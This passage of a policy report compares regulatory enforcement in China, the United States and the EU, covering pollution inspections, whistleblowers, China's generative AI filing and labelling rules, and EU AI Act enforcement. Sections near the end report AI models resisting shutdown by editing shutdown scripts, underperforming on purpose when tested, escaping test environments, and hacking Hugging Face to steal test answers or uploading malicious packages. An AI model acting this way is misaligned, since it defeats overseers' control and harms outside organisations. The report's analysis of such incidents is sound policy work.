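Monitoring instruments cannot punish polluters, so since 2015 Beijing has also sent out inspection teams. Karplus and Wu found that the teams' effect on power plants was temporary. During the visits the plants cut electricity production as well as emissions, and afterwards they ran above their usual level. Other researchers disagree about what lasted. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found lasting improvements after the first round, mainly in PM10 and sulphur dioxide. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports reductions in particles and carbon monoxide but none in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide or ozone. Both papers report improvements in particles, the pollutant Beijing stressed when it judged cities.

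Central environmental inspections have at least become routine. By August 2026, teams had covered all 31 provinces three times, according to Xinhua's *中央生态环境保护督察已实现三轮全覆盖督察* (2026). In October, five more teams set out, two to inspect national ministries and three to look for pollution in caves, sinkholes and valleys (Xinhua, *China deploys five teams for latest batch of environmental inspections*, 2026). Monitoring stations would not normally detect waste in caves and sinkholes.

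A factory's closure is easier to verify than its compliance with pollution rules. An official can fake a year of emissions records, but a superior can see at a glance whether a factory is running or has been demolished. Beijing therefore gets results by ordering closures, an approach the political scientist Denise van der Kamp calls "blunt force regulation" in *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023). These closures sometimes hit firms that had obeyed the rules or had just bought cleaning equipment. Local officials also use closures to meet targets. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018) describes an internal order from December 2017 in which a city government shut a list of polluting firms until its three water stations showed acceptable readings.

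Blunt closures reduce pollution, but they also weaken the incentive to comply, since a firm that spends money on safety may close along with its careless neighbour. Regulators also learn little from them, because a bureau that shuts every factory on a list doesn't need to find out which ones were dangerous, or why.

### An experiment with public complaints

Citizens can supply some of the information that officials withhold. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a national field experiment, *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024). They followed about 24,600 large polluters that had to publish readings from their emissions monitors. For each firm, they randomly chose what volunteers would do if it exceeded its limit: send a private complaint, post a public one addressed to the local regulator on Weibo (a Chinese site similar to Twitter), or do nothing.

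Public complaints cut violations by about 62 percent and the concentration of sulphur dioxide in emissions by about 12 percent. Private complaints helped much less. When the researchers added likes and shares to some of the public posts at random, regulators put more effort into those cases. Pollution did not rise at firms that drew no complaints, even in cities where most firms drew them, so regulators did not seem to be neglecting other firms.

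This is the best evidence that a centralized state can use public pressure to enforce its rules, and it helps explain why the hotlines in Karplus and Wu's study achieved so little. Those complaints went privately to visiting inspectors who soon left, while a Weibo post stays visible to the regulator's superiors. But the volunteers complained about one firm at a time, over local violations that the state had already published, and such complaints are close to what Lorentzen expects censors to allow. The volunteers could not have complained about a hazard that the firm kept out of its data.

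### Do open societies hear more?

American research on publicity points the same way. From 2009 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, usually issued a press release when it proposed a fine above a cutoff, about $40,000 in most regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, compares what happened around workplaces just above and just below the cutoff, which should otherwise be similar. After a press release, inspectors recorded 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. Employers seem to have complied more because they feared how their workers would react.

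A press release about a safety violation costs almost nothing, but the agency has to inspect the workplace first, and someone has to read the news. When the US administration changed in 2017, OSHA at first stopped issuing most of these releases. Local newspapers, which carried many of them, have also been closing, and the United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, found that after a closure, local facilities of listed companies committed 1.1 percent more violations and paid 15.2 percent more in penalties. The true rise in violations may be larger, because the study counts only those that regulators caught.

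Regulators in pluralist states can also be lenient for local reasons. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The gap resembles the one between federal and state workplace inspectors, and in both cases the lenient officials didn't have to censor anyone. A journalist who read a state supervisor's reassuring verdict would have had no reason to investigate.

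American officials have gamed pollution monitors as well. Under federal rules, many monitors took a reading only every sixth day. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to show that the air was slightly cleaner on those days. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* tests whether local governments switched monitors off when they expected bad air, and identifies 14 metropolitan areas where clusters of monitors fit that pattern. The manipulation looks smaller than China's was before monitoring there was automated, though nobody has measured the two in the same way. Researchers could publish both studies, including the names of places, without a propaganda department's approval.

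### Employees who talk and companies that pay for silence

Employees often know about a danger before anyone else does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, journalists 13 percent and the federal securities regulator 7 percent. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or lost much of their responsibility.

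Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets people who report fraud against the government keep a share of what it recovers. These rewards mostly apply in health care, where employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The law offers much less to workers who report safety hazards. Under the main federal workplace safety law, they have 30 days to complain of retaliation and cannot sue on their own if the government declines to take the case.

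China also pays informants, and since 2018 has offered up to 300,000 yuan for reporting serious workplace hazards or hidden accidents. But the reports normally go to the safety authorities, which may have missed or tolerated the hazard, and informants they ignore have few other places to go. No newspaper or court would take up the case of the drug company researcher who visited the regulator 35 times.

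Companies in pluralist states can legally buy silence. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, stopping the engine and disabling the airbags. Its engineers had seen the problem about a decade before the company recalled any cars. After Brooke Melton died in a crash in Georgia in 2010, an engineer working for her family discovered that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. General Motors settled the family's case confidentially in September 2013. It recalled some of the cars the following February, and the family's lawyer wrote to the federal regulator that the recall left others out. The company widened the recall within days. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

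Judges sometimes help to keep such secrets. In 2019 Reuters found that they had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest groups of product-defect cases in the federal courts over 20 years. A lawsuit can therefore uncover a danger without the public learning of it. This secrecy is weaker than a censor's because it binds only the parties and a second victim can sue, but some victims will die before the public finds out.

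### Smoke, river water and what only employees know

Instruments work best for monitoring something that leaves the site, happens often and can be checked by a second instrument that local officials don't control. Smoke meets all three conditions. Satellite data exposed the false air readings before 2013 and again after 2016, so even a government that censors its press could have caught the cheating by comparing the satellite data with the reported readings. River pollution is harder to track because a station measures only the water that passes it. Airliner landing data are nearly as good as smoke readings because a recorder is on board for every flight.

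Other dangers produce no reading until the accident. A chemical plant whose backup cooling system is switched off emits nothing unusual. A sensor on the system could show that it is off, but only if the regulator thought to require one and the manager did not disconnect it. Laboratory tests also detect only what someone thought to look for, as the melamine in Chinese milk showed. No instrument can show that a company's engineers know about a defect, that a manager forged last month's maintenance log, or that an inspector accepted a bribe. Regulators learn these things from people inside the company, or from its documents after someone forces the company to disclose them.

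Centralized states therefore seem able to match pluralist ones on steady, visible harms if they spend enough on monitoring and keep changing their methods as officials adapt. They are weaker on hidden hazards, and probably weakest where the leadership sponsors the project. In Lorentzen's account, a ruler tolerates bad news because it concerns local officials. The ruler gains much less from allowing reports that a national priority is unsafe, because those reports concern the ruler.

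Pluralist states have an advantage in finding hidden hazards, but it is uneven because it depends on employees willing to risk their jobs and on someone who will listen to them. A tip can also make ordinary inspection far more effective in either kind of state, as it did at the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng.

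## How does China enforce its rules on generative AI?

China checks the answers its chatbots give the public, both before and after launch, but covers most other risks only with advice. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, is unusually easy to police in one respect, because a regulator can test a chatbot by typing questions into it, without needing access to a site as a factory inspector does. It is much harder to find out whether a model could help someone hack a power grid, or whether it would hide its actions from the people running it.

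The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their services from producing illegal content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. A draft published that April included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the agencies dropped them from the final version.

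The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff.

### The test before launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou, Zhejiang province, wants to launch a chatbot. It first assesses its own model. In practice, it does so against the national standard GB/T 45654–2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that manages it, designed it to support official approval, so the maker of a public chatbot can hardly ignore it. The main tests are as follows, as translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

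| Test | Material | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | At least 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of answers free of all listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5 percent |
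| Training data | Everything used in training | 4,000 items checked by people, 10 percent of the data by software | 96 percent clean by hand, 98 percent by software |

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are classed as violations of socialist values, including subversion and separatism as well as terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve are commercial offences or harms to individuals, such as copyright infringement and defamation, and the last two are inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. This mixture makes more sense in Chinese, where *anquan* means both safety and security. The list does not explicitly mention hacking, biological weapons or loss of human control, although instructions for spreading a disease would presumably count as promoting terrorism or endangering people's health.

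Under the third test, a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse anything political. The test questions must include China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so the model needs acceptable answers on these subjects. The company should also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it every week.

Because the pass marks are averages, a chatbot could pass despite failing every question on one type of risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions covered that risk, about 25 would appear in the 1,000-question sample. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers to all 25 but made no other mistakes would still score 97.5 percent. Officials can also ask their own questions, though, and they are probably much less forgiving of a model that endorses separatism than of one that defames a celebrity.

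Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the standard. Their engineers understand the technology better than officials do, but the companies also helped to set the test that their own products have to pass. CSET says it is unclear how far the state can enforce the stricter parts, such as obtaining consent before using personal data in training, when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

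### Filing through a provincial office

The company then applies for filing, the procedure by which a public generative AI service passes a security assessment and enters the CAC's register. It gives the Zhejiang cyberspace office its assessment report, test questions, list of blocked keywords and instructions for data labellers. The provincial office reviews and tests the model, and the CAC in Beijing then does its own review.

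In July 2024 the *Financial Times* described the audit of a Hangzhou company's AI model. Officials carried it out in a conference room at the company's office. The model failed the first time, and because the reason was unclear, the company had to consult its competitors and guess what to change. The model passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

Filing has since become routine. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that 796 services had filed by 28 February 2026, 48 of them that year, so 748 had filed by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps that run on an already filed model had completed registration, a lighter procedure that local offices handle. Every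 app must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number.

The register grew by two thirds in ten months, so the procedure is not blocking the industry. Its strictness is harder to judge, because the CAC announces how many services passed but not how many failed.

Provincial offices have the same conflict of interest as the city environmental bureaus that policed local factories. Zhejiang is home to both Alibaba and DeepSeek, and its government wants them to grow. But a provincial office would struggle to hide a chatbot that breaks the rules from Beijing, since anyone in the capital can open the app and ask it about Taiwan. The CAC depends much more on the company and the local office for information users cannot see, such as records of where training data came from.

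Censorship also applies more to the service than to the model. When DeepSeek's app became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not answer questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Copies of the same model running on foreign computers often gave fuller answers.

### Labels and artificial companions

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have also required labels on AI-generated content. Providers must add a visible label. Under the accompanying mandatory standard, the height of the label text on an image must be at least 5 percent of the length of the image's shortest side, and the label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. Social media platforms read the metadata and mark the post as AI-generated. If they find no hidden label,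 they can still mark the post as possible or suspected AI content, based on what the user declares or what their own software detects.

Officials can check visible labels easily, but unlabelled content is harder to identify. Users can crop a label out of a picture or strip the file's metadata. The rules also let a provider supply a file without a visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

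The first labelling penalties of 2026 came on 12 February, when the CAC concluded investigations of several online platforms over unlabelled AI content and published them as model cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026). The CAC also sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI that year, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). Both belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so a company's size did not protect it from being named. Mills gives no amount for any fine.

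The most recent binding rules, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026, cover AI companions and took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, compares the final rules with a December 2025 draft. The agencies narrowed the scope from all human-like AI to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, which leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, while the final rules require the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

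The agencies tightened protections for children. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. By the end of October, the CAC's register had begun to list companion services separately, and one of the 133 filings from the previous two months was for a new human-like service. These rules follow much the same pattern as the Interim Measures, where the state gave way on requirements that companies found hard to meet but kept the ones it cared about most.

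### How large are the penalties?

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. For banned content, the most relevant is the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases. That maximum equals roughly five minutes of revenue for Alibaba, which took in about 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025. For Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, it equals more than 3 percent of its 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan.

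The CAC can impose far larger fines under other laws. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan, more than 4 percent of the company's revenue the previous year, for breaking data laws. The CAC has announced no similar fine for breaking the AI rules.

Losing access to users threatens an AI company more than a fine does. In August 2023, just before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. Huawei's app store now checks whether an AI app has filed and whether it labels its content. App stores therefore help the CAC enforce its rules, and an app without a filing number may never reach most phones.

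Local offices can also suspend a service. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing found that an AI writing website had generated prohibited content. It issued a warning and ordered the site to switch off its writing tool for 15 days.

The harshest known punishment went to two people behind Alien Chat, a small company's companion app whose characters produced obscene text. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They appealed. The court applied the ordinary criminal law on pornography, so the case shows that chatbot developers are also subject to laws that are older and much harsher than the AI rules.

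### A campaign every spring

The CAC runs yearly internet clean-ups under the name *Qinglang*, or "clear and bright". In April 2025 it began one against the misuse of AI, and by June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. It began another on 30 April 2026 and in July published the results of the first phase, which Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reprinted. Officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), deleted over 6 million pieces of content, penalised 26,000 accounts and removed nine open datasets.

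The same announcement describes what local offices did:

- Beijing's office combined companies' self-inspections with regular patrols and technical screening, and took down a number of apps.
- Shanghai's office told platforms to improve their channels for complaints and to publish notices about what they had removed.
- In Zhejiang, officials made companies correct weaknesses in content filters and training data, and then test the models repeatedly.
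- Jiangsu's office opened a channel for reports of five kinds of violation, including data poisoning, in which someone plants false material for AI models to absorb.
- In Guangdong, several departments worked together on online patrols, site visits and formal summonses to companies.

The CAC cited five large developers as good examples in the announcement. It praised Huawei for the checks in its app store, Alibaba for better filtering and Zhipu for a system that reviews long conversations. It also praised MiniMax for blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek for screening its training data for planted material. A heading in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) could suggest that these companies were the targets, but the CAC reported no penalty against any of them.

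China therefore enforces its AI rules through both routine supervision and campaigns. The CAC adds new services to its register throughout the year, and Beijing's office reports regular patrols. But most of the published action against services after launch comes in campaigns with a start date, phases and large totals. The first phase in 2026 targeted unfiled services, weak filters, poisoned data and missing labels. Unfiled products, weak safeguards and missing labels were also targets in 2025, so a year of routine supervision had not dealt with them. In about two months, officials acted against more than six times as many products as there were services and apps on the official registers at the end of October.

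The higher total in 2026 could mean that officials worked harder or that there were many more AI products to find. The CAC supplies all the figures, and they count what officials removed, not what remained online. The power plants that Karplus and Wu studied had automatic monitors, but there are none to check the CAC's figures against. An outside researcher could sample videos before and after a campaign and count the missing labels, which would be a much better test than the CAC's totals.

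### Advice about the gravest risks

TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the third version of its main guidance on AI risks, in September 2026, and the government presented it at the opening of the national Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. The framework openly discusses loss of control. It describes models that refused an order to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, models that performed badly on purpose when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to get better scores. TC260 says that AI shows signs of improving itself and that people should watch whether its development will move beyond human control.

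TC260 warns that people without technical skill can now launch complex cyberattacks by typing instructions, and that an agent with a legitimate task might start an attack by itself. The 2025 version listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk, and AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had raised biological risks along with loss of control.

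A company that ignores China's AI Safety Governance Framework faces no penalty. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from 2024, as a toolbox rather than hard law, and the third version is not hard law either. AI Safety in China notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements for it. The official guidelines on AI emergencies mention the most dangerous risks only briefly.

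State bodies have started to measure some of these risks. In February 2026, a think tank under the industry ministry added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. That July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on another state-led benchmark, which covers more familiar problems such as data leaks and false answers. Developers can still complete the filing for a model that does badly on either benchmark.

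AI research projects face one binding check, an ethics review before they begin. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies required universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to carry out these reviews. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The rule covers laboratory research, which the Interim Measures do not. However, the committee usually belongs to the institution whose projects it reviews, and detailed standards for reviewers had not yet been published when the rule was issued.

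Companies have also made safety promises, though none carries a penalty. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed commitments organised by an industry alliance close to the industry ministry. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect them against theft and be more open about their limits. Zhipu was also the only Chinese company among the original signatories of a set of international commitments made in Seoul that May.

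| Subject | Status | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Political and other banned content | Binding | Provincial offices and the CAC, before and after launch |
| Labels on AI content | Binding | Platforms, app stores and the CAC |
| Children and AI companions | Binding since July 2026 | The CAC |
| Ethics of research projects | Binding | The institution's own committee, plus outside experts for high-risk projects |
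| Hacking by users | Partly binding, since spreading viruses is a crime | The companies, with police after the event |
| Dangerous capabilities and loss of control | Advisory | Nobody is obliged to |
| Commitments of 2024 | Voluntary | The companies themselves |

The advisory documents still matter because they can quickly become formal standards in China. TC260 published a technical document on chatbots in February 2024, and the national standard based on it took effect 21 months later. TC260 has since proposed eight new standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two. Xinhua's count in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) suggests that the committees can produce them.

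It is less certain that China's leaders want strict rules on the most dangerous AI capabilities. In July 2026 Xi Jinping made his first known reference to AI "loss of control" in a speech at China's main AI conference. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from Stanford University's DigiChina research project, cautions that this does not show that China's leaders worry about the same risks as AI safety researchers abroad. Shen thinks central command requires leaders to make their wishes plain at every level. They have done this for banned content, but so far there is little sign of it for dangerous capabilities.

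### What developers do on their own

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's supervision. TC260 notes that others can remove the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. The filing rules cover public services and do not require approval to publish weights, so companies largely decide for themselves whether to do so. China introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026, but AI Safety in China judged that they would not end open releases.

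On 14 August 2026 Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, announced that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The company said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. It contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

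A two-week delay gives defenders some time to find and repair flaws, but it does nothing afterwards because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Supporters of open release argue that it also helps defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open models partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them. Which side benefits more depends on whether attackers exploit flaws faster than owners fix them.

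The Beijing company Moonshot changed the model itself, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported that month in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Even so, this precaution should outlast Zhipu's, because users would have to retrain the model to restore the missing skill.

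Around the start of December 2026, DeepSeek also issued a risk policy, although no Chinese rule required it to. These steps are evidence that some developers take the risks seriously. But each company chose its own measure and judged for itself whether it was enough, and a competitor that took neither step would not have broken any AI rule.

### The law that China has promised

China has no national AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive one, Caixin reported. Wang also promised further legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI.

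A law would remove one obstacle to heavier penalties. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, and in most cases the State Council does not let such rules set fines above 100,000 yuan. The national legislature can set fines of any size and tie them to a company's revenue. It could also settle which ministry is responsible for the most capable models, a question that now involves at least the CAC, the industry ministry and the planning agency.

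Standards for a model's whole life cycle could matter more than fines, because China now checks models mostly when a company offers a service to the public. If the new standards were binding and covered training, a developer might have to test a model for hacking skill or deception before releasing its weights or using it internally. Wang announced no such requirement and gave no date for the standards.

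Legal scholars have drafted several versions of an AI law. A group at Nanjing University published a short draft in April 2026 that would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and place extra duties on high-risk systems. It leaves the details to later regulations, so the CAC and other ministries would probably decide how strict the law is. Scholars at two institutions in Beijing had already written drafts more than twice as long.

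It is unclear when China will pass a single AI law. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that it was too early for one, because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. By 31 July, the planning agency was promising to speed the law up, according to TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site. The agency's spokesman described the law as part of a plan to let the AI industry develop both quickly and steadily.

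## How do the United States and Europe enforce their AI safety rules?

Unlike China, the European Union has binding rules on the most dangerous AI capabilities. It has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 but has not yet fined anyone for breaking them. In the United States, a few states have passed laws on the most capable ("frontier") models, while the federal government relies mainly on companies' promises. Both systems had their first serious test in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into the computers of real organisations.

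### Tests that reached the real world

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a closed test environment. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

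Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

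The companies told the public about these failures themselves, unlike the Chinese mine owners who paid families to stay silent. But the failures would have been harder to hide, because the victims were outside organisations that could publish what they found. When a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it, and nobody knows how often that happens.

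### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55* requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models from theft. The Commission, the EU's executive, lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the harms in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

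A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the duties. According to its text on the AI Act Documents site, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

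Twenty-one companies and organisations have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the big Chinese developers are missing from the list, though the Act still binds them if they offer models in Europe. Companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, writes Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

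The EU has been much slower with the Act's other main part, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but on 27 July a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the delay came partly because technical standards were not ready. Most high-risk systems already on sale when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their makers change them substantially.

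The amendments also tightened some rules. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, now has sole authority over most products whose maker also built the underlying model. This moves oversight of the largest companies' chatbots away from national regulators, some of which might have been lenient to attract investment.

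### Large powers and a small office

Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model with access to its source code, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's owner, 3 percent is more than €9 billion, while the law usually applied to enforce China's chatbot rules caps fines at 10 million yuan. A company can also be punished just for refusing to hand over information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, according to a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

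The European Commission's AI Office had just over 140 staff in June 2026, with more than 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds. The Commission announced 38 more people for the office as enforcement began (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). But the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, and five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

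Sixty independent experts advise the office, and it has only a handful of frontier developers to watch, so its job is more like a nuclear regulator's than a food inspector's. However, the EU's extra capacity for testing models, especially for hacking skills, will not be ready until 2027, according to the schedule Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, gave in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

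The office did not yet have the legal powers to make Anthropic give it access to the Mythos model, which the company restricted in April because it was so good at hacking. The EU asked for access for months. In May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). While Anthropic was still holding out, OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June. From August a company that refused could be fined, though the office still prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

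### The first European cases

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information around the end of August. In one set, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. In a separate set, it asked selected frontier developers how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

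After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public. Both accounts can be true, since Benifei does not work for the Commission. It isn't publicly known whether the companies met the code's five-day limit.

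OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

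The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers say this exempts the incidents. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that may come from a model's development, and the code, which both companies signed, covers incidents throughout a model's life. The exemption is also hard to apply to a model already on sale. Sol seems to have been on the market, since developers were comparing it with rival models on a public leaderboard in July.

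If the companies win this argument, the Act, like China's Interim Measures, will not cover unreleased models. The Commission could still intervene once a company put a model on sale, but by then the most dangerous tests would be over.

Any fine is probably years away. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At the same speed, a case against OpenAI would end in late 2028. Part of the delay comes from protections for the accused, who can read the Commission's file and respond to its preliminary findings. The Chongqing office suspended an AI writing website more quickly, but it was dealing with a small company and a simple violation.

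The Commission also risks US retaliation when it fines American companies. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under another law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same reaction, which gives the Commission a reason to accept commitments from a company instead. The Act lets the Commission make those commitments legally binding and close the case.

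### California's high bar for an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

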